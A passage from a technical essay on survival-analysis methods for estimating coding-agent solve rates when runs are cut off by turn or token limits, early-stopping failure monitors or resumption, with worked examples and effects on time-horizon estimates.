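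The calculation also depends on the order of patches within each interval, which has to be assumed because Gao and Peng give only the totals. The table puts all the correct patches in an interval before all the wrong ones. The opposite order would give 69% by turn 64 and 100% by the end. If the single longest run ends in a correct patch, the estimate at the end is 100% whatever the other 99 runs did, because only that run remains at that point and its success makes the last factor zero.

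The same method can estimate failure if a wrong patch is treated as the event and a correct one as censoring. With the order assumed in the table, it estimates that 100% of runs end in a wrong patch. The estimates for success and failure then add up to 182%.

The Kaplan-Meier calculation is correct, but it estimates how many tasks the agent would solve if every run that ended in a wrong submission had instead continued with the same chance of success as the runs still going. Something like this happens when agents may resubmit, as in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. But an agent that has just submitted a wrong patch has often misdiagnosed the bug, so there is little reason to expect it to do as well as one that is still investigating. Allowing resubmission makes it possible to measure how well it does instead of assuming it.

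The size of the error depends on when the wrong submissions occur. Espuny-Pujol illustrates this with two imaginary groups of 100 patients. In each group, 30 patients relapse and 40 die without a relapse. If all the relapses come first, Kaplan-Meier gives the correct relapse risk of 30%. If all the deaths come first, only 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, so the estimate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

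Coding agents are closer to the harmless case, because their wrong patches tend to come late. If each of Claude's 75 successful runs is paired with each of its 25 failures, the successful run is shorter in 62% to 83% of the pairs, so the estimate is only three points too high at turn 64. The estimate is further off for models that fail more often. Under the same assumption about order, the final estimates are 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for GPT 4.1, whose actual solve rates were 63% and 62%.

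### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

The remedy is cumulative incidence, the share of runs in which a given event has happened by a given turn. Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the standard estimator for it in 1978, and *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) defines both this estimator and Kaplan and Meier's. The Aalen-Johansen estimator uses the number of runs still going at each turn and the number of those that solve their task at that turn.

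Let *t*₁, *t*₂, … now be all the turns at which at least one run submits a patch, right or wrong. As before, *nᵢ* is the number of runs still going just before turn *tᵢ*, and *dᵢ* is the number that solve their task then. Let *wᵢ* be the number that submit a wrong patch. The estimated share of runs that have not submitted anything by turn *t* is

*Q*(*t*) = (1 − (*d*₁ + *w*₁)/*n*₁) × (1 − (*d*₂ + *w*₂)/*n*₂) × …

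This is the Kaplan-Meier formula with any submission as the event. To solve its task at turn *tᵢ*, a run must first reach that turn without submitting and then succeed. The estimated share of runs solved by turn *t* is therefore the sum

*F*(*t*) = *Q*(*t*₀) × *d*₁/*n*₁ + *Q*(*t*₁) × *d*₂/*n*₂ + …

over all submission turns up to *t*, where *Q*(*t*₀) = 1 because no run has submitted anything at the start.

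A wrong submission reduces *Q*, so every later turn can add less to the total. In the mistaken calculation, it only reduced the number of runs at risk, which made each later success count for more.

For Claude, the four intervals contribute

- 1 × 24/100 = 0.24
- 0.73 × 22/73 = 0.22
- 0.48 × 17/48 = 0.17
- 0.25 × 12/25 = 0.12

The estimated total for correct patches is 63% by turn 64 and 75% by the end, which matches what happened. The corresponding estimate for wrong patches is 25% by the end, so the two final estimates add up to 100%. The order of correct and wrong patches within an interval no longer affects the estimates.

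### When every run has the same limit

The estimate at turn 64 is 63%, the same figure the evaluator gets by dividing the number of successes by 100. The formula makes the two figures equal for any set of runs that share one silent limit, as long as nothing else interrupts them.

Let *N* be the number of runs and *L* the limit. Before turn *L*, a run can leave the group only by submitting a patch, so the number still going after turn *tᵢ* is *nᵢ* − *dᵢ* − *wᵢ*, which is the next *n*. Each factor in *Q* is therefore the next *n* divided by the current one. When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except the latest *n* and the original *N*, so the value of *Q* just before turn *tᵢ* is *nᵢ*/*N*. The contribution of that turn to *F* is then

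(*nᵢ*/*N*) × (*dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) = *dᵢ*/*N*

Adding these up gives

*F*(*t*) = (number of runs solved by turn *t*) / *N*

for every *t* up to *L*. This is the budget curve that McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Past turn *L*, no runs are under observation, so *nᵢ* is zero and the hazard *dᵢ*/*nᵢ* becomes 0/0. The estimator is undefined there. If someone extends the curve past *L* as a flat line, they are assuming that none of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

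So an evaluator who scores stopped runs as zero and one who treats them as censored get the same number and differ only in what they call it. Even with survival analysis, estimating the eventual solve rate from that number requires further data or assumptions.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the agent study mentioned earlier, records the step at which an agent first makes a "claim", an action that ends the episode. It censors every episode still going at step 20, so its Kaplan-Meier curves should match the simple proportion of episodes without a claim at each step. The study also reports the area under each curve up to step 20, which is the average number of steps before a claim if episodes without one count as 20. This summary is sensible because it doesn't depend on what would have happened after step 20.

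### Why a shared limit is still independent censoring

A shared turn limit may seem to violate the assumption of independent censoring, because most runs that reach it are slow runs on hard tasks, and these succeed less often than runs that finish earlier.

But the assumption compares stopped runs with runs that are still going at the same turn, not with runs that finished earlier. With a limit of 64 turns, the evaluator stops every run that gets that far, without selecting among them. The evaluator also sets the limit in advance, and it is the same for a run that would succeed at turn 65 as for one that would never succeed. A clinical trial that closes after five years likewise doesn't record when its longest-lived patients die, but its estimates for the first five years are still sound.

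Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, distinguish two requirements, independence and positivity. Independence means that, given what is known about a task, when the evaluator stops watching is unrelated to when the agent would succeed. Positivity means that every run has some chance of being observed for as long as the question requires. A shared limit fully satisfies independence, but it fails positivity for any question about later turns because no run is observed past the limit.

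Limits that vary from task to task, like Terminal-Bench's time limits, can violate the independence assumption if the evaluator pools the results. After an hour, only runs on tasks with long limits are still under observation. Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen would use them to stand in for the stopped runs on other tasks, even though those tasks may be much easier. The evaluator can avoid this by analysing tasks with different limits separately, though each analysis then ends at the limit for its tasks.

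### Token limits on a scale of turns

Censoring can also depend on the outcome when an evaluator sets a limit in one unit and reports results in another. Under a token limit, a run that adds more text per turn reaches the limit in fewer turns. A limit of 2.5 million total tokens allows 70 turns if each turn adds 1,000 tokens, but only 49 if each adds 2,000.

Imagine 100 runs under this limit, half of them concise and half of them wordy because they keep producing long error messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that none submits a wrong patch. By turn 49, 30 concise runs and 10 wordy ones have solved their tasks. The limit stops the other 40 wordy runs there, while the other 20 concise runs continue, and 10 of those succeed by turn 70. On a scale of turns, the estimated share solved by turn 70 is

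1 − (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 10/20) = 70%

This assumes that half of the 40 wordy runs would also have succeeded by turn 70. If only five of them would have, the true figure is 55%. If the wordy runs were instead the careful ones, the estimate could be too low.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring runs in the unit in which the limit was set. In tokens, all 100 runs have the same limit, and counting the runs solved within a budget gives the correct solve rate for every budget up to that limit.

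Segre and colleagues warned about a version of this in 1991. They advised setting limits in operations that always take the same amount of time, because a limit on search steps favours a program whose steps have become slower. Turn limits have the same weakness, since a late turn costs much more than an early one. Segre and colleagues also noted that results are hard to interpret when several limits apply at once. The runs used in *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, were limited to 100 turns, two hours, and $9 or $26 depending on the model. Which limit ends a run depends on how the run goes, so the runs have no common cut-off point in turns, time or money.

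### Monitors that stop failing runs

The clearest case of outcome-dependent censoring is a monitor designed to stop runs that are likely to fail. StopLoss, one such monitor, is a small language model trained on completed runs and their test results. It uses the three most recent actions and their results to estimate the probability that the run will fail, first after five steps and then every three steps. If the probability reaches a fixed threshold, the run ends.

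Liang and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying it on complete recordings, so they know how every stopped run would have ended. They set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration sample. On SWE-bench Verified with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, it stayed below that rate, stopping 3 of 306 successful runs and 6 of 119 failing ones. On a harder set of 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 40 of 144 successful runs and 30 of 69 failing ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that it stopped more successful runs there partly because those runs were longer, and the additional checks gave each one more chances to cross the threshold.

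An evaluator who saw only the monitored runs would have to decide how to treat the stopped ones. The table shows the results that two simple choices would give on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, calculated from the published rates. The last row uses Claude Opus 5 as the monitor instead of StopLoss.

| Agent and monitor | Runs stopped | Of those, would have succeeded | True solve rate | Dropping stopped runs | Counting them as failures |
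|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss | 70 | 40 | 67.6% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, StopLoss | 30 | 9 | 50.2% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 5 | 38 | 5 | 50.2% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

With Luna, the monitor was only slightly better than chance at identifying failures. More than half of the runs it stopped would have succeeded, so counting them as failures lowers the solve rate by 19 points, while dropping them raises it by five. Opus 5 was much more accurate, so in that case counting stopped runs as failures is safer than dropping them. As a monitor becomes more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to count the runs it stops as failures and more misleading to drop them or treat them as ordinary censored runs.

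Some evidence suggests that early monitors mostly detect difficult tasks rather than failing attempts. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested several ways of predicting failure from the first 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of a run. The predictions were modestly useful for comparing runs on different tasks, but no better than chance for comparing attempts at the same task. Across 32,406 attempts, a trained monitor ranked a failed and a successful attempt at the same task correctly 50% of the time.

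If that holds generally, evaluators should be able to reduce the bias from early stops by running each task several times and comparing attempts at the same task, because the monitor would be stopping attempts within each task almost at random. The bias would remain for tasks on which the monitor stops every attempt. The finding also does not cover monitors that act late in a run, when a stuck agent may be easier to recognise.

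### Inverse-probability weighting

When stopping depends on how a run is going, evaluators can correct for it by giving more weight to the runs that continue. For example, if a monitor flags certain runs and the evaluator lets a random quarter of them continue, each flagged run that continues should count four times, because it also represents three that stopped.

Let *yᵢ* be 1 if run *i* succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and let *gᵢ* be the probability that the evaluator lets that run continue to its end. The weighted estimate is

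solve rate = (1/*N*) × (sum of *yᵢ*/*gᵢ* over all runs that continued to their end)

where *N* is the number of all runs, including the stopped ones. Runs that the monitor never flags have *gᵢ* = 1 and count once.

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss flagged 70 runs, and 104 of the unflagged runs succeeded. If the evaluator had let ten of the 70 continue, chosen at random, each would have counted as seven. On average, 5.7 of the ten would have succeeded and counted as 40 successes, so the estimate would have averaged (104 + 40)/213, or 67.6%, which is the true solve rate. A single draw of ten would typically miss that rate by about 5 points, because one more or one fewer success changes the estimate by 3.3 points. With 35 runs continued, the typical error would be 2 points, but the monitor would save correspondingly less.

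StopLoss as published can't provide this correction because it stops every run whose score reaches the threshold. That leaves no continuing runs with such scores to give extra weight to, and *gᵢ* is zero for the stopped runs, so the formula would divide by zero. The monitor's decisions do meet the independence requirement once the evaluator accounts for its recorded scores, because they depend only on those scores.

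Maor Lotan and colleagues designed a system that meets both requirements. Before an agent starts a task, the system predicts a number of interactions within which it should succeed in, for example, 90% of cases. Users often stop their agents early, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The organisation can continue some of the stopped runs in an isolated copy of the environment. For each run, the system sets a probability of continuing up to the predicted number, then uses that probability to decide at random. The probability is therefore known, and it never falls below a fixed minimum.

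In their setting, a checker tests the agent's work after every interaction, and the run continues until the work passes or someone stops it. In an ordinary coding benchmark, a wrong submission also ends the run, so the evaluator has to count it as final too.

Weighted estimates vary a lot when the weights are large. On software tasks, the plain weighted method made predictions that were reliable but needlessly high. Maor Lotan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a guess for every run. Applied to solve rates, the correction works as follows. Let *p* be the guessed chance that a flagged run would succeed, made before deciding whether to continue it. A run that stops counts as *p*. A run that continues counts as

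*y*/*g* + *p* × (1 − 1/*g*)

If *g* is a quarter and *p* is 0.6, a run that stops counts as 0.6, one that continues and succeeds counts as 2.2, and one that continues and fails counts as −1.8. A run that would succeed counts as 2.2 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. A run that would fail averages to 0, which is also correct. These averages are the same for any value of *p*, so the estimate is unbiased even if *p* is a bad guess, although a more accurate guess makes it less variable.

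The method depends on knowing *g*, which is easy if a random number generator decides which runs continue. If an engineer watches the runs and stops those that look hopeless, the evaluator must estimate *g* from whatever was recorded. The result is biased if the engineer reacted to something that wasn't recorded, and the evaluator can't tell from the data whether this happened.

A silent limit shared by all runs has no such uncertainty, but *g* is zero for every run after the limit. Weighting can help there only if the evaluator lets a random sample of runs continue past the limit.

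## What can be learned about runs beyond the cut-off

If every run has the same turn limit, the results are compatible with a range of eventual solve rates. An evaluator can narrow that range by making assumptions about the stopped runs or by letting some of them continue. An evaluator can test both approaches on Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline runs from Gao and Peng's experiment, because all 100 ran to the end and 75 succeeded.

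### Worst-case bounds

Under a silent limit of 64 turns, 63 of Claude's runs would succeed, 12 would end in a wrong patch and 25 would be unfinished. The eventual solve rate is 63% if all 25 would have failed and 88% if all 25 would have succeeded. In general, it lies between

(runs solved) / *N* and (runs solved + runs stopped) / *N*

where *N* is the number of all runs. The width of this range is the share of runs stopped. With a limit at the median, Claude's range would be 46% to 94%.

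These bounds describe only the 100 runs. If the evaluator treats the runs as a sample from a larger set of tasks, adding a 95% margin at each end widens the range to about 54% to 94%.

Unlike the methods below, the bounds hold whatever the reason for stopping. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a stop at a preset step budget as ordinary censoring, but excludes runs that ended because the software couldn't parse the model's output. A parsing failure may be a sign that the run was going badly. For example, the software in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* stops an agent after three malformed responses in a row, and such a run shouldn't be pooled with runs that reached the limit.

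### Extrapolating from the last finishers

A simple guess is that the stopped runs would succeed as often as the runs that finished just before the limit. Between turns 53 and 64, 23 of Claude's runs finished and 17 of them succeeded. The estimate is then

63% + 25% × 17/23 = 81%

which is six points too high. Gao and Peng's counts for the other two models give errors of similar size in the same direction.

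| Model | Worst-case bounds | Same success rate as the last interval | Same decline again | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63–88% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54–79% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT 4.1 | 54–78% | 68% | 65% | 62% |

The estimates are too high because longer runs succeed less often. The "same decline again" column allows for this. Claude's success rate fell from 88% between turns 45 and 52 to 74% between turns 53 and 64, so another drop of the same size would leave 60% for the stopped runs. This reduces the errors to two or three percentage points. However, finding a rule that works is easy when the answer is already known, and with so few runs in each interval, chance alone could move Claude's estimate by about five points.

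The decline isn't universal either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents that have a fixed budget of computing time for their experiments. With the agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This may be because an agent keeps going when its search is going well. The share of stopped runs that would have succeeded also varies between evaluations, from almost none for Model E in the joint government tests to about 96% for Kimi K3 in Smékal's, so an evaluator can't rely on a figure measured on someone else's agent.

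### Parametric tails

Statisticians often extend a curve by assuming that event times follow a standard mathematical distribution. Wang and colleagues note that these parametric methods are more accurate than others when the assumption is right.

The simplest distribution is the exponential, in which the hazard never changes. Of the 48 runs still going after turn 52, 23 submitted a patch in the next 12 turns, a hazard of about 5.3% per turn. If the hazards of submitting a correct patch and a wrong one both stay constant, the 25 stopped runs would eventually split as those 23 did, with 17 correct patches for every 6 wrong ones. The estimate is again 81%, because the simple guess above is equivalent to an exponential extrapolation.

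The exponential assumption also predicts when the 25 stopped runs would finish. Half of the remaining runs would finish every 13 turns, and the 25 would average about 83 turns in length. The 100 baseline runs took 5,704 turns in total. If the 27 shortest averaged between 30 and 40 turns, the 25 longest averaged roughly 83 to 93. The extrapolation's average length is therefore about right, although its success rate is wrong.

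The Weibull distribution allows the hazard to change. The share of runs in which the event has not yet happened by turn *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*a*)^*k*)

where *a* sets the time scale. The hazard rises over time if *k* is above 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and stays constant if *k* is exactly 1. But the expression always approaches zero as *t* grows. Anyone who fits it to solving times alone has assumed that every run will eventually solve its task.

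### Cure models

Cure models remove that assumption. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952 on populations in which some patients are cured and never have the event. For coding agents, where the event is success, the "cured" runs are the ones that never succeed. The share solved by turn *t* is

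*F*(*t*) = *p* × *F*₀(*t*)

where *p* is the eventual solve rate and *F*₀(*t*) is the share of the eventual successes that have already happened by turn *t*.

An evaluator sees only the product of *p* and *F*₀. Claude's 63% at turn 64 could mean that *p* is 63% and all the successes have happened, or that *p* is 88% and 72% of them have. The evaluator has to assume a shape for *F*₀ to choose between these. The table shows the results of fitting four standard shapes to Claude's solve rates of 24%, 46% and 63% at turns 44, 52 and 64.

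| Assumed shape of *F*₀ | Estimated eventual solve rate |
|---|---|
| Weibull | 64% |
| log-normal | 67% |
| log-logistic | 69% |
| inverse Weibull | 74% |

Every curve passes through the three points because each has three adjustable parameters. An evaluator who knew the length of every run could check which shape fits best before turn 64, but not which one is right afterwards. The inverse Weibull comes closest to the true 75%, but the data up to the limit would have given no reason to trust it over a shape that misses by eleven percentage points.

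According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), observation must last until everyone who will ever have the event has had it. If it ends earlier, a patient who is cured and one who will relapse later are "observationally indistinguishable". Twelve of Claude's 75 successes came after turn 64, so its data do not meet this condition. The tutorial also cites an analysis of six cancer trials at two follow-up times, in which early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

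Medical researchers often look for a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that this check can be ambiguous and lead researchers to overestimate the share of patients who are cured. For an agent, the equivalent mistake is to underestimate the eventual solve rate. McFadyen and colleagues check for a plateau numerically. They compare the solve rate at the limit with the rate at half the limit, and call growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in budget. For Claude at 64 turns, the same calculation gives at least 130 points per tenfold increase, so there is no sign of a plateau.

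A more formal check, also described in the tutorial, divides the share of eventual successes still to come by the share of all runs not yet solved. Follow-up counts as sufficient if the ratio is below 5%. For Claude, the true ratio is 43%, but the evaluator has to calculate it from a fitted curve. The Weibull curve gives 3% and passes, while the log-normal gives 17% and fails. The check can therefore give the wrong result when follow-up is too short, which is the problem it is meant to detect.

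*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) uses a cure model to decide when a cheap model should hand an unfinished task to a stronger one. It puts a task in the "cured" group if the stronger model failed it in a single run from the start. Lei and Huang caution that this is only a modelling convention, since the stronger model might still have finished from a state the cheap one had reached. Evaluators should be equally careful about calling a task unsolvable for an agent after one failed run.

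### Forecasts from cheaper runs

AISI lists as an open question whether runs with smaller budgets can show how an agent would perform with a large one. It is developing forecasting methods and trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which increasing a model's budget no longer lets it solve harder tasks.

One way to extrapolate beyond the cut-off is to use the pattern AISI found in its hacking tasks, where each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. This rule fails on Claude's data. Going from 52 to 64 turns added 17 points in 0.3 of a doubling, or 57 points per doubling, so the predicted solve rate at 128 turns is 120%. AISI observed the pattern across budgets that differed by large factors and tasks of widely varying length. The rule may be reasonable in the middle of such a curve, but it can't hold indefinitely because a solve rate can't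 exceed 100%.

Another approach is to predict each run's outcome separately. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains two classifiers on complete runs by other agents on the same benchmark. One detects signs of success and the other detects signs of failure, such as an agent repeating an edit and getting the same error. The classifiers estimate the outcome after every step of a new agent's run. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, the run ends and the prediction becomes the run's score.

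On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy, which removed 26% of all steps. Each classifier was trained only on runs by agents other than the one it was tested on. The tested agent's measured solve rate changed by an average of only 1.1 points, partly because runs wrongly classified as successes offset those wrongly classified as failures.

This success doesn't carry over directly to a turn limit, because EarlyEval stops the runs that are easiest to predict, whereas a turn limit stops the ones that have lasted longest, which may be much less predictable. EarlyEval also needs complete runs by other agents on the same tasks, so it can't help with a task that no agent has finished. If the training runs had reached a limit and been counted as failures, the classifiers would learn to reproduce the undercount.

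*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a forecasting test for agents whose work is scored repeatedly during a run. A language model is given the first 5% to 20% of a run and, in some conditions, a description of the agent and the task. It then forecasts the best score reached at later points, up to the end of the budget. The test compares GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a curve-fitting program. Runs in which the score never improves after the cut need separate treatment, because repeating the last value predicts them without error and no forecaster can do better. A bug-fixing run usually has no such series of scores, so a forecaster would have to work from the transcript or from tests that the evaluator runs on intermediate patches.

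### Giving some runs a higher limit

The evaluator can avoid these assumptions by observing some runs for longer. Suppose that, before the experiment, the evaluator picks 40 of the 100 runs at random and gives them no limit. The other 60 have a limit of 64 turns, and no agent is told which group it is in. On average, ten of the 40 will still be going after turn 64.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator uses all 100 runs up to turn 64 and only the unlimited ones after that. If five of the ten continuing runs succeed, the estimated eventual solve rate is

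63% + 25% × 5/10 = 75.5%

Under Aalen-Johansen, each continuing run counts as 2.5 runs, because ten runs represent the 25 that reached turn 64. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same weight, since each run had a 40% chance of being allowed to continue, and 1/0.4 is 2.5. The weights differ when, by chance, the share of those 25 runs allowed to continue isn't 40%. If only eight of the 25 came from the 40 unlimited runs, Aalen-Johansen would raise their weight to 25/8, or about 3.1. Fixed weights of 2.5 would make them represent only 20 of the 25 runs, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

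The selection has to be random, as with the weighting of monitored runs. If the higher limit is finite, say 200 turns, the estimate applies to that limit, and the evaluator needs new worst-case bounds for any runs still unfinished.

Because the limit is silent, the evaluator can also wait until a run reaches turn 64 to decide at random whether it continues. Maor Lotan and colleagues designed a system that makes this kind of random decision. It can use budget left over from earlier tasks on later ones, as long as expected spending stays within an average budget per task. But it continues runs only up to the predicted number of interactions, and estimating the eventual solve rate would require continuing the selected runs until the agent stops.

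### Resuming a sample of stopped runs

If the evaluator has saved the state of every stopped run, they can wait until the experiment is over, then draw a fixed number of those runs at random and continue them to the end.

Let *n* be the number of stopped runs, *m* the number resumed, and *s* the share of all stopped runs that would succeed. The stopped runs contribute *n*/*N* × *s* to the eventual solve rate, and the evaluator estimates *s* from the resumed sample. The standard error of that contribution is

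(*n*/*N*) × √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*m* × (*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1) )

The first fraction under the root is the usual variance of a proportion. The second reduces it because the sample comes from a small, fixed group, and it reaches zero when the evaluator resumes every run. For ten of Claude's 25 stopped runs, with *s* = 12/25, the result is

0.25 × √( 0.48 × 0.52/10 × 15/24 ) = 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so its total width would be about half that of the worst-case bounds. An evaluator who didn't know *s* could plan for the same error, since the formula gives its largest value, also about 3 points, when *s* is one half.

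A small sample is especially useful if most of the stopped runs would fail even with more turns. If all ten resumed runs failed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that at most five of the 25 would have succeeded, and therefore that the eventual solve rate would be at most 68%.

Predictions can make the estimate from the same sample more precise without introducing bias, as in the weighting method described earlier. If the predictor assigned each stopped run an 80% or 20% chance of success and those probabilities were accurate, the standard error would fall from 3.1 to about 2.5 points.

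All this depends on the resumed run behaving like one that was never stopped. Each possible action must be as likely as it would have been without the stop, though the actions taken may differ because the model chooses partly at random. The evaluator therefore needs the same model version, settings and tools, and the exact history that the model would have received at turn 65, including any summary of earlier turns and any hidden reasoning that the provider carries over.

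Resuming a run also means restoring the agent's working environment, which may include a running server, a half-filled database or variables set in an open terminal, as well as the edited files. A snapshot of the whole machine is therefore safer than a copy of the project. Yang and colleagues reconstructed patches by rerunning the recorded commands, which almost always restored the code, but they didn't show that this restores everything else.

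Finally, the agent must not learn about the interruption. The message in Gao and Peng's extension reveals it, which could make the agent wrap up quickly. Switching models also changes what the sample measures. When Lei and Huang let a stronger model continue from states that a cheap one had reached, it solved many tasks that had been failing, but those results don't show what the cheap model would have done.

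### What the extra runs cost

Continuing ten runs past turn 64 takes about the same compute whether the evaluator stops and resumes them or gives them a higher limit from the start. Resuming lets the evaluator choose exactly how many runs continue, while a higher limit avoids the need to save each run's state.

Gao and Peng don't report the cost of Claude's turns past turn 64, but their totals allow an estimate. It assumes that the 27 shortest runs averaged 37 turns, that the runs in the next two groups averaged the midpoint of their interval, and that each turn added the same amount of text. On those assumptions, about a tenth of all turns came after turn 64, and they accounted for about a quarter of the $585 total, or $140. The table uses that figure.

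| Stopped runs continued | Extra cost | Standard error from leaving the rest unfinished | Standard error including the choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $28 | 5.1 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | $56 | 3.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 15 | $84 | 2.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 25 | $140 | 0 | 4.3 points |

The last column treats the 100 tasks as a sample. Even if every run continues to the end, the estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, because a different 100 tasks would have given a different result.

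For Claude, continuing only a sample of the stopped runs is a poor way to save money. Continuing ten of every 25 costs about $501 per 100 tasks, compared with $585 for running all 100 to the end. But sampling gives less precise estimates, so the evaluator would need about 152 tasks, at a total of around $760, to match the precision of 100 complete runs. Prompt caching makes late turns cheaper, which strengthens the case for finishing every run.

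The result reverses if a few very long runs account for most of the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline cost $408, and its runs with a countdown at the 75th percentile cost $129. If runs with a silent limit cost about the same, continuing 40% of the stopped runs would give the same precision as the full baseline for about $335. Savings could be larger on the longest tasks. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A billion tokens cost $300 even at the cached price of $0.30 per million.

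Sampling also suits an evaluator who already has stopped runs and wants to know whether the turn limit mattered. Resuming five of them would show whether nearly all the stopped runs are hopeless or nearly all are close to success. This would cost $28 for Claude.

### Agents that never stop by themselves

The eventual solve rate is based on the assumption that agents stop. All of Claude's baseline runs ended, but Model E kept announcing that it was giving up without ending the run, and half of GLM-4.7-Flash's runs were still unfinished after 250 steps. Running every attempt to the end isn't possible for agents like these.

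The share of runs solved by a given turn never falls as turns increase and can't exceed 100%, so it must approach some final value, even if some runs go on forever. Maor Lotan and colleagues set the time to success of such runs to infinity. But no experiment can confirm the final value, because a run that hasn't succeeded after a thousand turns might succeed on the next one.

The final value also depends on the rules the evaluator chose for ending runs. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, submitting an answer didn't end the run. On four of the five main benchmarks, 92% to 100% of runs ended because another model judged that the agent had submitted equivalent answers at least three times in a row. The rest used up their tokens, as did about a third of the runs on Terminal-Bench. Requiring ten equivalent answers instead of three might have produced more successes. McFadyen and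 colleagues also warn that the judging model may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

When agents get feedback and unlimited submissions, the eventual solve rate can become almost meaningless. An agent with an independent 1% chance of being right on each attempt would succeed 63% of the time within 100 attempts and 95% within 300, and its eventual solve rate would be 100%. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent could have guessed its way to the right answer.

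In these cases, a better target is the solve rate at a large, stated budget, reported with the share of runs still unfinished at that point. If an evaluator reports that 63% of runs were solved, 12% ended in a wrong patch and 25% were unfinished at 64 turns, readers can work out the bounds themselves. They could not tell from the 63% alone whether more turns could have changed the result.

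## How limits affect time horizons and comparisons between models

Evaluators often summarise an agent's solve rates on many tasks as a single time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in 2025, and AISI uses it too. A limit on turns or tokens removes more successes from long tasks than from short ones, which changes the time horizon. The size of the change also depends on the curve the evaluator fits.

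### Fitting the curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models on 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take around 30 hours. For most tasks, the length *t* is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of *t*, which can be written as

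probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

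A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

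An invented example shows what happens when a limit affects only the longest tasks. An agent attempts equal numbers of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Without a limit, it solves 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of them, respectively. A logistic curve fits these results exactly because the odds of success fall by a factor of three each time the task length quadruples (9 to 1, 3 to 1, 1 to 1, 1 to 3). The 50% horizon is 4 hours.

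Suppose a token limit is too small for the 16-hour tasks, and the agent's success rates are 90%, 75%, 50% and 0%. The agent still solves half of the 4-hour tasks, but the best-fitting curve shifts towards the 0% result.

| Results and curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 4 hours | 42 minutes |
| limit, slope fitted again | 2.5 hours | 48 minutes |
| limit, slope kept from the unlimited fit | 2.6 hours | 27 minutes |

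Refitting the slope lengthens the 80% horizon, even though the agent has only lost successes. The zero makes the curve steeper, which raises the predicted success rate on short tasks. METR (2026), in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, explains that better results on long tasks can likewise lower the 80% horizon, because a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately.

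If the evaluator keeps the slope fixed, both horizons fall by about a third. Results from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, support a similar approach. They found that a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on nearly all their measures. The choice of curve affects horizons even without a limit. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

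### AISI's horizons at two token budgets

AISI has measured how much a real limit affects time horizons. It usually calculates horizons for its hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. With that cap, it estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon of the most capable models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

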